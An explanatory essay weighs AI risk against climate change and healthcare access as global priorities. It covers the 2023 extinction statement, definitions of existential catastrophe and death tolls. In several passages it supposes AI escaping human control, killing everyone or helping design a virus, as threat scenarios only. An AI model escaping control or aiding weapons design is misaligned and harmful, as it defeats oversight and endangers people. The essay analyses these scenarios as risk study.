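# Ranking AI alongside climate change and healthcare access among humanity's existential priorities

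## What is being compared, and why are these problems put on one list?

Governments, charities and people choosing careers have to decide which of the world's problems to work on first. In recent years, many of them have listed risks from artificial intelligence (AI) alongside climate change and lack of access to healthcare. Some rank problems by how much harm they do today. Others ask which problems could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and call those problems existential. The two tests produce quite different rankings, and much of the argument over AI's place comes from people using different tests.

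The three problems also do their harm in different ways. Lack of healthcare kills people every day, though hardly anyone thinks it could end humanity. A woman may bleed to death after giving birth because the nearest clinic with the right drug is a day's travel away. Doctors already know how to prevent most deaths like hers, but they lack the money, staff and supplies. The policy goal is therefore universal health coverage, meaning that everyone can get the care they need without financial hardship.

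Each year's emissions add to the warming caused by earlier ones, so the damage from climate change, through heat, flood and drought, mounts over decades. How bad it could get is uncertain. *Global existential risks*, by the Canadian government's foresight analysts at Policy Horizons Canada, describes "runaway" climate change as a rise in temperature much faster than expected. Conditions once thought to be centuries off would arrive within a few decades, leaving too little time to adapt. The paper notes that some lists of existential risks have recently added this runaway case; fewer lists include ordinary climate change.

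AI is already causing some harm, and there is a disputed chance that it will later cause a single irreversible disaster. A scientific panel that the United Nations set up in 2025 included both in its first report. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026), the panel listed misinformation, discrimination, privacy violations and cyberattacks, as well as "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people at almost everything, which could become difficult to control. Researchers can count cyberattacks, but a permanent loss of control over AI could happen only once, so they have no past cases from which to estimate its likelihood.

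### The statement of May 2023

AI's place on these lists owes much to a few months in 2023. In March, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months (Goudarzi, 2023). In early May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in an interview that AI could be a "more urgent" threat to humanity than climate change (Reuters, *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, 2023). He had just left Google's parent company, Alphabet, to speak freely.

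On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories called for efforts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI to become "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". In a short preamble, the organisers explained that they kept the statement brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and because they wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts shared that concern.

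More than 350 people had signed by the day of release. They included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award (computing's highest prize), and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Signatories from the other fields on the list included the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the climate scientist Alan Robock and Bill Gates, whose foundation is one of the largest funders of global health. Their signatures are evidence that a person can care a great deal about climate or health and still want AI on the list, though we can't tell from them how any of these people would rank the three.

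The sentence commits its signatories to less than many readers supposed. It applies the word "extinction" only to AI, and describes pandemics and nuclear war as "societal-scale" risks. "Such as" leaves the list open, and "alongside" doesn't rank the risks or imply that they are equally probable. The Center itself blurred this by heading its press release with the claim that the risk of extinction from AI was on a scale with nuclear war. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* went further and told readers that the signatories thought AI as likely to cause extinction as pandemics and nuclear war, a claim that was not in the sentence they signed.

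On the day the statement was released, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed out in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the signatories had not mentioned catastrophic climate change, which in their view had very likely already begun. Sasha Luccioni, a climate specialist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Vice about people putting AI on the same level as "climate change and pandemics". She was wrong about the wording, since the statement leaves out climate change, but her objection still holds. Millions of people are already suffering from climate change and disease, whereas she regarded the destruction of humanity by AI as very hypothetical.

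Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority ought to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, the company heads among them should shut their data centres at once. If the signatories instead believe that the danger depends on a scientific advance nobody can foresee, the harms AI is already doing should come first.

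This leaves out a third position, roughly the one the organisers held, that the danger is some years away and preparing for it will also take years. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, made this point in the press release by recalling that the public was not paying attention to pandemics before COVID-19. The argument also depends on timing. Lazar and colleagues supposed that most of the signatories thought runaway AI was "a way off yet". By July 2026 the UN panel had concluded that AI was advancing rapidly in reasoning, coding and science. Rapid progress doesn't prove a risk of extinction, but it makes the belief that the danger is far off a weaker reason for keeping AI off the list than it was in 2023.

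A writer in Fortune (2023) argued instead that AI was not comparable to the other two risks. COVID-19 had killed almost 7 million people, and the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had probably killed more than 200,000, while AI had done nothing on that scale. This is a fair description of the past, but it is a poor test of what belongs on the list. Most people fear nuclear weapons mainly because of the war that almost broke out during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and the writer cites that near miss as well as the dead. If near misses count, the argument is about what could happen, and past deaths can't settle it.

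### António Guterres and the word "existential"

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has put climate change and AI side by side in his speeches. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he spoke of "serious, even existential threats" from runaway climate chaos and from the runaway development of AI without guard rails (*At Davos Forum, Secretary-General Warns of Global Norms Collapsing*). In his address to the forum a year later, he dropped the word "even" (*Guterres al Forum Economico Mondiale*, 2025). He said that everyone who lived through the Cold War understood the threat of nuclear annihilation, but that "nuclear is no longer alone", and he named the climate crisis and ungoverned AI as the two new threats.

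In September 2026, six days before world leaders met in New York, the pair became three when Guterres told reporters that the existential threats were runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report, adds that he spent nearly half of his remarks on AI. The Korea Times' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026) reports that he returned to all three in his farewell speech to the General Assembly on 22 September.

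Guterres uses "existential" more loosely than researchers do. In 2025 he explained the word by saying that climate change and AI "threaten to upend life as we know it", but many things could do that without ending it. Of his three threats, inequality is the hardest to fit into the researchers' stricter meaning. The columnist Majid Rafizadeh, in *Addressing Guterres' triad of 'existential threats'*, asks whether each could permanently halt humanity's progress or would only cause severe disruption, and he describes inequality as multiplying the other two. Risk researchers would call that a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely without being one.

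Healthcare is on none of these lists. In the 2025 speech it comes up only as a field that AI might improve, through earlier diagnosis. Economists and charities put it on priority lists because they ask how much illness and death a given sum would prevent, and they find that cheap treatments for poor people do very well by that standard. So the three problems share a list partly because two groups with different tests have been adding to it.

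### Terms for comparing them

Policy Horizons Canada's analysts define existential risks as things that could destroy all human life or permanently limit humanity's development. Researchers distinguish these from global catastrophic risks, which could cause very great harm worldwide but from which humanity might still recover. For example, a new virus that killed one person in ten would cause a global catastrophe. About 800 million people would die, more than in any war or plague on record, but the survivors would still have farms and libraries and could rebuild within a few generations. A virus that killed everyone would cause an existential catastrophe. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a virus that kills 99 people in 100, because nobody knows whether the survivors would recover. The Canadian analysts concede that the line is clearer in theory than in practice.

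To compare a harm that is certain with one that is only possible, people often use expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose an official can pay for one of two projects. A vaccination drive will certainly save 100 lives. A safety programme has one chance in 1,000 of preventing a disaster that would kill a million people, so its expected value is 1,000,000 ÷ 1,000, or 1,000 lives. By this measure the safety programme is ten times better, even though in 999 cases out of 1,000 it saves nobody. If the chance were one in 20,000, its expected value would be only 50 lives and the vaccination drive would rank higher. The ranking therefore depends on a probability that the official may have had to guess.

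The neuroscientist Blake Richards and three co-authors distrust such sums when extinction is one of the outcomes. Their paper, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compares the case for prioritising extinction from AI with Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If extinction is infinitely bad, any probability above zero makes it outweigh every other problem. They are right about that, but the method also works if extinction is counted as a finite loss of eight billion lives. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss comes to 8,000 expected deaths, which an official can compare with the figures for other problems and may well find smaller. Their objection still has some force because nobody knows whether one in a million is the right number.

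Lives are a crude unit, because a treatment may add two years to one patient's life and fifty to another's, or relieve pain without extending life. Health economists therefore count healthy life-years, usually called quality-adjusted life-years or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year of illness counts as some fraction of that. A heart operation that gives a patient ten more years at 0.8 of full health is worth 10 × 0.8 = 8 healthy life-years. A drug for chronic pain that doesn't extend life but raises a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.9 for twenty years is worth 20 × 0.3 = 6. The operation does more good per patient. But if it costs $4,000 and the drug costs $1,500, each healthy life-year costs $500 with the operation and $250 with the drug, so a clinic with a little money to spare should buy the drug.

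### Three separate questions

Much of the quarrel over the 2023 statement came from treating three questions as one, though each can be answered independently. The first is which problems are existential. The second is which problems deserve additional effort, such as another million dollars or another year of someone's career. The third is whether people have to agree on the first two before governments can act.

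An asteroid strike is an existential risk, but few people would make preventing one a top spending priority. Richards and colleagues accept that a large asteroid could wipe out humanity, and they observe that societies spend little on preventing an impact because one is improbable and the money would have to come from more pressing work, such as the transition to clean energy. Healthcare problems can be urgent without being existential. A cholera outbreak in a refugee camp does not threaten humanity's survival, but a week's delay in responding kills people whom a few packets of rehydration salts would have saved.

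Deborah Raji, a computer scientist quoted in Vice, asked in 2023 why a problem should need the label "existential" to matter. A problem can matter without the label, which adds information about the worst case, above all that there would be no second attempt at solving it. That is a reason to give a problem weight, but it must be balanced against how likely the worst case is and how much good the next dollar would do.

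Policy Horizons Canada's analysts seem too quick to reduce the whole debate to how governments should divide limited attention and money among threats that differ in likelihood and timing, because that treats the third question as already answered. Richards and colleagues reject the idea that extinction from AI belongs alongside climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, but they expect that everyone can agree to keep autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Guterres, who does call AI an existential threat, wants no life-and-death decisions left to machines. A government could adopt the nuclear rule with the support of both, and neither would have to change their mind about the ranking. It is less clear that this works for a budget, because money spent on one problem can't be spent on another.

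## What makes a problem existential?

Policy Horizons Canada's analysts use a definition that closely follows one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. In Bostrom's words, the bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

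Under this scheme, lack of healthcare is terminal for the people who die of it but endurable for humanity as a whole. Bostrom classed moderate global warming as a global, endurable risk, like worldwide recessions. The risks he counted as existential include a superintelligence with badly chosen goals and warming that feeds on itself until the Earth resembles Venus, where the temperature is about 450°C. The Canadian analysts' "runaway" case is much milder than this Venus-like warming.

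"Endurable" is a harsh word for some of what it covers. Bostrom's examples include a ten-year Nazi-style empire, which he says would be horrible. But he also calls the worst wars and epidemics of the past "mere ripples" from the standpoint of humanity as a whole, which people who work in healthcare may find hard to accept. The remark makes sense only as a claim about what decides humanity's long-term fate, not about how much suffering a problem causes.

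A problem can also qualify because people are uncertain how bad it could be. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it couldn't have, but Bostrom calls the test the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, applies the same standard to climate change. In 80,000 Hours' *#72*, a podcast interview, he describes trying to rule out the Venus scenario. He found a paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause it. Then he learned of a related process, the "moist greenhouse" effect, which might add 40°C. Scientists were less sure they could exclude that one. He expects neither to happen, but he still counts climate change as an existential risk because he can't rule out that it would be the end of humanity.

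The bar for calling a problem existential is low. Bostrom's list even includes the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. We therefore can't infer much about how probable a catastrophe is from its inclusion on such a list.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) quotes two later definitions that have become standard. Bostrom's, from 2013, covers the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, as well as "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Ord's, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), mentions only "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which includes extinction because a species that dies out loses its potential too. In *WE'RE ALL PLAYING RUSSIAN ROULETTE*, a University of Oxford alumni article, Ord puts it more simply: either everybody dies, or civilisation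 collapses and can't recover.

It isn't obvious what "potential" means here, or who decides which developments are "desirable". Hilary Greaves, also a philosopher at Oxford, works through alternative definitions and asks which events each would count as existential.

### Extinction

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and many people use the term this way. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, quoted in IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, refers to a risk that "threatens the existence of our entire species".

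Greaves finds two faults with defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction. First, humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only an early extinction can be a catastrophe worth planning against. Second, the species does not matter in itself. If our descendants evolved into a different species and lived well, or left a ruined Earth for good homes elsewhere, the outcome need not be terrible. She therefore amends the definition to the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", where "sentient" means able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain.

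Under the amendment, AI systems replacing humanity wouldn't automatically be an existential catastrophe, because the systems might have good lives of their own or create other beings that did. Most people who fear extinction from AI are afraid for themselves and their children, and that possibility would hardly console them. Greaves is asking how bad the event would be from an impartial point of view, not whether the victims would have reason to prevent it.

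Even the amended version leaves out cases that worry researchers just as much. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never arising again. A government with advanced technology might permanently rule the world and keep most people in misery. Greaves's third case is climate change that permanently reduces how many people the Earth can support without hastening human extinction. So climate change could count as existential without killing everyone, but only if the definition covers more than extinction.

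Some ethical views deny that extinction would be enormously bad. It is easiest to argue that it would be by adding up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, because extinction removes the welfare of all future people from the total. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist anyway, so it is hard to say whom the absence of future generations would harm. Philosophers who think that preventing suffering matters far more than creating happiness may also doubt that an empty world would be a tragedy. Others conclude from how humans treat animals that the planet would be better off without us.

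These views cause trouble for Greaves's definition, which counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction or worse. Someone who thought extinction only mildly bad would have to call every mildly bad event an existential catastrophe. That person might still dread a permanent world dictatorship and want a word for it, but would need a different standard. For people whose doubts come from the treatment of animals, Greaves suggests measuring only the value of the human lives that would be lost. She leaves the other cases open and assumes that extinction would be enormously bad.

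### Loss of value

A definition that covers more than extinction could say that an existential catastrophe is any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Measuring a fraction requires a zero point, which Greaves sets at humanity's immediate and painless extinction. For illustration, we can say that the future as things stand is worth 100.

In a hypothetical case, a dictatorship takes over the world. The future will be worth only 5 if the regime lasts, but there is a 1% chance that people will overthrow it quickly, which would make the future worth 100. If we judge events by their actual results, the takeover is an existential catastrophe only if the regime lasts. Nobody living under it can be certain whether it will.

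Judging by results also makes some innocent acts count as existential catastrophes. Helping someone across a road slightly alters the rest of their day and, through many small accidents, changes which people are born later. If one of those people grows up to impose a permanent dictatorship, the help was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but mostly harmless, since refusing to help was just as likely to produce a tyrant, and no sensible person would spend money on preventing either.

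Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself, as drownings are part of a tsunami, would exclude the road, but it would also exclude extinction, because most of what humanity would lose by dying out lies in the centuries afterwards. Counting only harm that someone could have predicted is more promising, and leads to the idea of expected value.

On this approach, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the *expected* value of humanity's future. Greaves's condition, in simplified notation, is:

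E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X))

E is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is the expected value if event C happens, and E(X) is the expected value if humanity dies out at once. α is the fraction that counts as large. For the dictatorship, E(C) is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. The takeover destroys about 94% of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe from the day it happens, even if people later escape by luck.

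Greaves says one might set α at 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable. The choice makes no difference for the dictatorship, but it could determine whether climate change counts as existential. Suppose that warming permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support from ten billion to four billion, and that those four billion lived as well as people would have otherwise. The loss would be 60%, which is existential at the 50% threshold but not at 90%. Lack of healthcare falls short of both thresholds. Even if it made human life 5% worse in every year from now on, the loss would be only 5%.

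Expected value depends on what people know, so it can fall just because they learn something. Suppose that people under the dictatorship think there is a 10% chance that it will last forever and a 90% chance that they will soon be free. If permanent dictatorship has a value of 5 and freedom a value of 100, their future has an expected value of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 100 = 90.5. If they then find proof that the regime is permanent, the expected value drops to 5. By the formula, the discovery looks like an existential catastrophe, although the real catastrophe happened when the dictators took power.

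Greaves's remedy is to consider only what an event would cause, not what it would be evidence for. Finding the proof doesn't make the regime any more permanent, so under this approach, which she calls "counterfactual imaging", the expected value stays at 90.5 and the discovery isn't a catastrophe. Similarly, if researchers showed that AI systems were much harder to control than anyone had thought, people would rightly become more pessimistic about the future, but the research itself would have done no damage and might help.

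Greaves also adds the word "permanent", to exclude a deliberately unrealistic case. A powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all living in torture, and after the year 2200 everything returns to normal. The loss could be as great as the loss from extinction, but it would end. Greaves prefers to exclude this case because the dangers people actually worry about aren't temporary in this way. Her final definition is an event that causes "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity".

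### Loss of potential

Greaves argues that "potential", the word Bostrom and Ord rely on, amounts to expected value once it is made precise. If it means the best future that is still possible, the dictatorship has destroyed no potential, since there is still a 1% chance of a future worth 100. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as it could, many of the worst cases are again excluded, because they are terrible only when humanity doesn't act wisely. The reading that gives sensible answers is expected value, which weights each possible future by its probability.

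This settles what "potential" should mean but leaves "desirable" open, and Bostrom noticed that the meaning of "desirable" greatly affects what counts as an existential risk. Many people want very much to go on living. If a desirable future must include most of the people alive today, then even smooth progress towards a splendid world eighty years from now would be a major existential risk, because nearly all of them would die before it arrived. Ordinary ageing and disease would then be part of the catastrophe. Bostrom declined to resolve the question. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that any definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values, and this example gives their objection some support.

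### Torres's "Great Challenges"

In *Facing Disaster*, the philosopher Torres (2018) proposes a different test for which dangers humanity must deal with now. A problem is a "Great Challenge" if it is significant, urgent and ineluctable (humanity can't avoid facing it). Torres finds three: environmental degradation, which includes climate change and the loss of species; the spread of technologies that let small groups do enormous damage; and superintelligent AI whose values conflict with ours. Each could by itself cause a significant loss of expected value in the future.

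The significance test is close to Greaves's definition. The other two tests, urgency and ineluctability, add timing and choice, which her definition ignores. A large asteroid strike could meet her definition, but such strikes are too rare to be urgent. Lazar and colleagues also asked that a global priority be urgent. Lack of healthcare is as urgent as anything on Torres's list, but humanity has survived with it for its whole history, so it isn't significant in this sense, and it also fails the ineluctability test.

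AI's place on the list is open to challenge on the third test because superintelligence, unlike the climate, is something people could in principle decide not to build. Superintelligence is unavoidable only if somebody will build it whatever others do, which is a claim about competition between companies and countries. It also isn't clear whether climate change would pass the tests alone, because Torres combines it with the loss of species.

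### The World Court and the island states

Most people use "existential" in a different sense from any of these definitions. They mean that something threatens the survival of a state or a people, or the conditions they need to live. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, used the word this way on 23 July 2025, when it described climate change as an "urgent and existential threat" and an "existential problem of planetary proportions".

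*ICJ* (Dunne, Gabbatiss and Lempriere, 2025) traces the case to 27 students at the University of the South Pacific in Fiji, who began a campaign in 2019. The government of Vanuatu took it up, and in March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what duties states have to protect the climate and what follows if they fail. All 15 judges agreed on the answer. They called the threat existential because of the consequences of warming, such as melting ice sheets, rising seas, more intense extreme weather and the irreversible loss of species, and did not estimate the chance of human extinction.

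ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* records that the General Assembly's questions singled out small island developing states. A rise in sea level that takes some beaches and farmland from a large nation could leave a country of low coral islands with no land at all. Its citizens might all survive by moving abroad, but they would still have lost their country. In Bostrom's scheme this is a local, terminal risk rather than an existential one, since he counts a risk as terminal if the victims live on but can never again have the sort of life they aspire to. Someone who follows Bostrom can therefore agree with the islanders about how bad the loss would be for them, while disagreeing about how many people must face such a loss before the word "existential" applies.

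"Planetary proportions" is a larger claim, because it extends the threat from the islands to everyone. Whether Bostrom would accept that claim depends on how far the warming goes and whether humanity could recover.

The judges' legal conclusions don't depend on the word "existential", however. According to ELAW, they held that states must prevent "significant harm" to the environment, a far lower threshold than the end of a country, let alone of humanity. They also held that where damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The opinion doesn't bind governments, but it may influence other courts. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN summary, reports nearly 3,000 climate lawsuits under way in some 60 countries.

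### Direct risks and risk factors

A problem that couldn't end humanity may still be a risk factor for some other catastrophe. Ord took this idea from his earlier work on global health. Health statisticians divide illness by cause, such as cancer or heart attacks, but they also ask how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked, because smoking contributes to several diseases without being one itself.

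Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. He has put the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and he thinks that eliminating the possibility of such a war might reduce that risk by as much as a tenth, or about 1.7 percentage points (1/6 × 1/10 = 1/60). The inputs are rough guesses, but the method lets him compare a risk factor with a direct risk, such as an asteroid, in the same units.

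Climate change may be both a direct existential risk and a risk factor. It is a direct risk if extreme warming could itself ruin humanity's prospects, and a risk factor if drought and flooding make a war between nuclear powers more likely. AI may also be both, since it could escape human control, which is a direct risk, or help someone design a deadly virus, which makes it a risk factor.

The argument for counting lack of healthcare as a risk factor is that it can delay the detection of a pandemic. If a new virus appears in a district with no laboratory and few doctors, people may die for weeks before anyone realises the disease is new. Ord recommends technology that can identify an unknown pathogen from a patient with mysterious symptoms, but the patient first has to see somebody who can take a sample. Universal health coverage would bring many more such patients to a clinic. Bostrom lists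 natural disease among the possible causes of extinction and asks what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold.

Healthcare access does have a link to existential risk through outbreak detection, but the link is probably weak. Most healthcare, such as safe births and heart operations, is valuable for other reasons and does nothing to detect outbreaks. Bostrom was also more worried about a virus that someone had designed to combine high mortality with a long period before symptoms appear. Patients would reach even a good clinic too late, and the attacker might release the virus in a rich city.

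Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an existential pandemic this century is one in 100 and that healthcare for everyone would prevent one such pandemic in 20. The total risk would fall by 0.05 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the effect Ord attributes to great-power war. That reduction would still matter a great deal to someone who cares about existential risk. But they could probably get most of it for less money by funding only laboratories and disease surveillance, and would have little reason to fund the rest of universal health coverage.

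The example also shows why a risk factor needs an estimate of how much it raises the risk. Bad schools, corrupt police and poor harvests all make some catastrophe slightly more likely, so almost any social problem would qualify if the size of the increase didn't matter.

### The three problems against each test

Greaves's definitions apply to events, but each problem on a public list covers many possible events. Neither AI that spreads misinformation nor a warmer summer is an existential catastrophe, for example. In the table, "yes" means that some possible outcome of the problem would meet the test, however unlikely.

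| Test | AI | Climate change | Lack of healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Yes, if AI killed everyone and left no sentient successors | Only with warming far beyond what scientists expect | No |
| Large loss of value, judged by results | Yes, if people lost control for good | Yes, if the Earth could support far fewer people for good | No |
| Permanent loss of a large share of expected value | Yes, even if a small chance of recovery remained | Depends on the severity and on the threshold | No |
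| Loss of the best possible future | Only if recovery became impossible | Only if recovery became impossible | No |
| Great Challenge | Yes, if somebody is bound to build superintelligence | Yes, together with other environmental damage | Urgent, but fails the other two criteria |
| Threat to a state, a people or the conditions of life | Yes, if people lost control of it | Yes, above all for low-lying island states | Possibly, for a small people facing an epidemic |
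| Risk factor | Yes, for instance by helping to design a virus | Yes, for instance by making war more likely | Yes, but probably a small one |

AI does well on the researchers' tests partly because its worst case is easy to describe as sudden and total, but that is not evidence that it will happen. Climate change does best on the test that the public and the Court use. The evidence is also strongest there, since the seas are already rising.

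### What a broad meaning gains and loses

The Court's broad use of "existential" benefits the islanders by acknowledging that they could lose everything they have as a nation. The researchers' definition excludes the end of their country, however final it would be for them, because people elsewhere would carry on. The Court's usage is arguably also closer to ordinary English, since a state that disappears has ceased to exist, whereas humanity would still exist, though in misery, under a permanent world dictatorship. Greaves has some sympathy with people who dislike calling cases like the dictatorship "existential", and she keeps the word mainly because the field already uses it.

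Both meanings are now in use, sometimes within the same organisation, and this causes confusion. The UN's highest court uses "existential" broadly, while the UN's Human Development Report has included a piece by Ord on humanity's long-term potential, according to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A minister who hears that climate change and AI are both existential could easily conclude that experts think each might end humanity and that the two deserve similar budgets. Neither conclusion follows if one speaker meant the loss of a country and the other meant human extinction.

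Suppose a minister runs a fund for existential threats and has to choose between sea walls for an island state and research on controlling AI. Both projects qualify under the broad meaning of "existential", so the label doesn't help the minister choose. Under the narrow meaning, the sea walls don't qualify, even if they would certainly save a country and the research would probably achieve nothing. The minister would do better to ask who stands to lose what, whether they could recover, and how likely the loss is.

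If "existential" covered every preventable death, it would mean little more than "very bad" and would no longer distinguish the harms that are beyond repair. Healthcare campaigners could argue that the word also applies to a mother who bleeds to death, since she loses her whole existence. But they can make their case without it, just as the Court's judges could base a state's duties on "significant harm".

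## How do the three problems compare in present harm and in worst cases?

Lack of healthcare kills far more people today than climate change does, and climate change kills far more than AI does, as far as anyone can tell. When researchers estimate the chance of a catastrophe from which humanity couldn't recover, the order is roughly reversed. The evidence for the first ranking is better, although even the death tolls depend on modelling.

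### Deaths that healthcare would prevent

*Tracking Universal Health Coverage (UHC)* (2025), published by the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), scores global coverage of essential care from 0 to 100, using 14 indicators. The score rose from 54 in 2000 to 71 in 2023. Over roughly the same period, the share of people in financial hardship because of medical bills fell from 34% to 26%. This share fell mostly because of declining poverty rather than better insurance, so poor families still have little protection when someone falls ill.

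WHO's *Universal health coverage (UHC)* (2025) estimates that about 4.6 billion people lacked full coverage of essential health services in 2023, and that 2.1 billion faced financial hardship from health costs in 2022. The 4.6 billion includes people who get some care, such as a farmer whose clinic vaccinates his children but can't treat his high blood pressure. WHO's coverage score has risen fastest for infectious diseases and is now lowest for long-term conditions such as diabetes. Since 2015 the overall score has risen at only a third of its earlier pace, and on current trends it will reach 74 out of 100 by 2030.

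*Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era* (Kruk, Gage and colleagues, 2018) estimates that 8.6 million people in 137 low- and middle-income countries died in 2016 for lack of good care. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. Of those who died for lack of good care, 3.6 million never used the health system, and 5.0 million used it but received poor care. The estimate covers 61 conditions and is based on comparing the share of patients who die in these countries with the share in 23 rich countries with strong health systems. It excludes deaths that public health measures would have prevented by stopping people from falling ill.

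To illustrate the calculation, suppose that 1,000 people catch a disease and 100 die, but only 20 would have died in the rich countries. Good care for everyone would have saved 80 people. To divide those 80 deaths between the two causes, the researchers need to know how many people stayed away from clinics and how many of them died. If 300 stayed away and 36 of them died, but only 6 would have died with good care, then staying away accounts for 30 deaths and poor care for the other 50.

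Nobody records the death rate among people who don't use health care, so Kruk and colleagues inferred it from the worse-performing countries in each region. This makes the split less certain than the total. *High-quality health systems in the Sustainable Development Goals era*, a commission report that uses the same analysis, gives a range of only 8.5 to 8.8 million for the total. That range reflects uncertainty about the number of deaths, but a different standard of good care would change the total more. The data are also ten years old, though researchers still cite the estimate, as in *Healthcare Deserts and Avoidable Mortality in Mexico*.

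"Lack of access" doesn't fully describe the 5.0 million deaths from poor care, because building clinics without training their staff would prevent few of them. Kruk and colleagues note that an Indian programme that paid women to give birth in clinics increased such births among more than 50 million women but didn't improve the survival of mothers or babies. Many of the clinics had no staff who could handle complications.

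Children make up much of the toll. About 4.9 million died before their fifth birthday in 2024, according to the UN estimates in Newsmax's *UN* (2026), and better access to care and cheap treatments would have prevented most of those deaths. Kruk and colleagues counted many of the same kinds of deaths, so adding the two figures would count those children twice.

The toll could rise because rich countries have been cutting aid. Development aid for health fell by just under 27% in 2025. A team led by Davide Rasella used the relationship between aid and death rates from 2002 to 2021 to project deaths up to 2030. Anews' *Aid cuts could kill 5.4M children under five by 2030, study finds* (2026) reports a projected 9.4 million extra deaths if aid keeps falling at its recent pace, and 22.6 million if it drops to about half its 2025 level. This is the closest thing to a worst case for healthcare.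 The disaster would be on the scale of a major war, but governments could limit it by restoring the aid.

Even these estimates are rough. *Update on Lives Lost from USAID Cuts* (Kenny and Sandefur, 2025) puts the lives lost through the fall in US aid spending at between 500,000 and one million. The wide range is understandable, since people who depend on emergency aid often live where nobody keeps good records. *We Don’t Know the Impact of Humanitarian Aid Cuts* (Kenny, 2026) calls for representative data from those places and warns that governments use the lack of it as an excuse to do nothing.

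### Deaths from climate change

The most recent figures come from the 2026 Lancet Countdown, an annual assessment of climate change and health by 146 researchers. Heat killed an average of 540,800 people a year between 2016 and 2023, according to Mail & Guardian's *Climate change puts SA’s young and old at greater risk* (2026). The researchers attribute 68% of those deaths, about 369,900 a year, to human-caused warming, a share they had not estimated before. They compared the estimated deaths with the number they would expect without human-caused warming, according to Hindustan Times' *How climate crisis is hurting India more than the world*.

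News reports have sometimes confused all heat deaths with the share due to climate change. The Straits Times' *Climate change must be declared ‘global health emergency’* reports that heat caused three million deaths between 2016 and 2023. The Pulse of NH's *Climate change is a ‘global health emergency’ and the harms are accelerating* (2026) links nearly three million deaths to climate change. The Pulse of NH's version fits the arithmetic. Eight years at 369,900 climate-related deaths a year comes to just under three million, while all heat deaths over the same period come to about 4.3 million.

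Besides the deaths from heat, wildfire smoke killed 154,000 people in 2024, according to Mathur (2025), *One person dies from extreme heat every minute worldwide*, though climate change didn't cause every fire. Deaths from hunger are harder to estimate. Grist's *‘A devastating global audit’ shows how climate change is undermining the health* (2025) reports that the Lancet researchers linked droughts and heatwaves to 124 million more cases of moderate or severe food insecurity in 2023 than in an average year between 1981 and 2010. The new estimate for heat deaths alone is already higher than the best-known WHO projection, from 2014, that climate change would cause 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from heat, malaria, diarrhoea and undernutrition together.

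Fossil fuels also pollute the air, and The Straits Times reports that this pollution kills 2.73 million people a year. Warming doesn't cause these deaths, but many of these people would live longer if countries gave up coal and oil for the sake of the climate, so there is good reason to count them when ranking climate *policies*. Including them brings the toll to about three million a year, well below the 8.6 million for healthcare.

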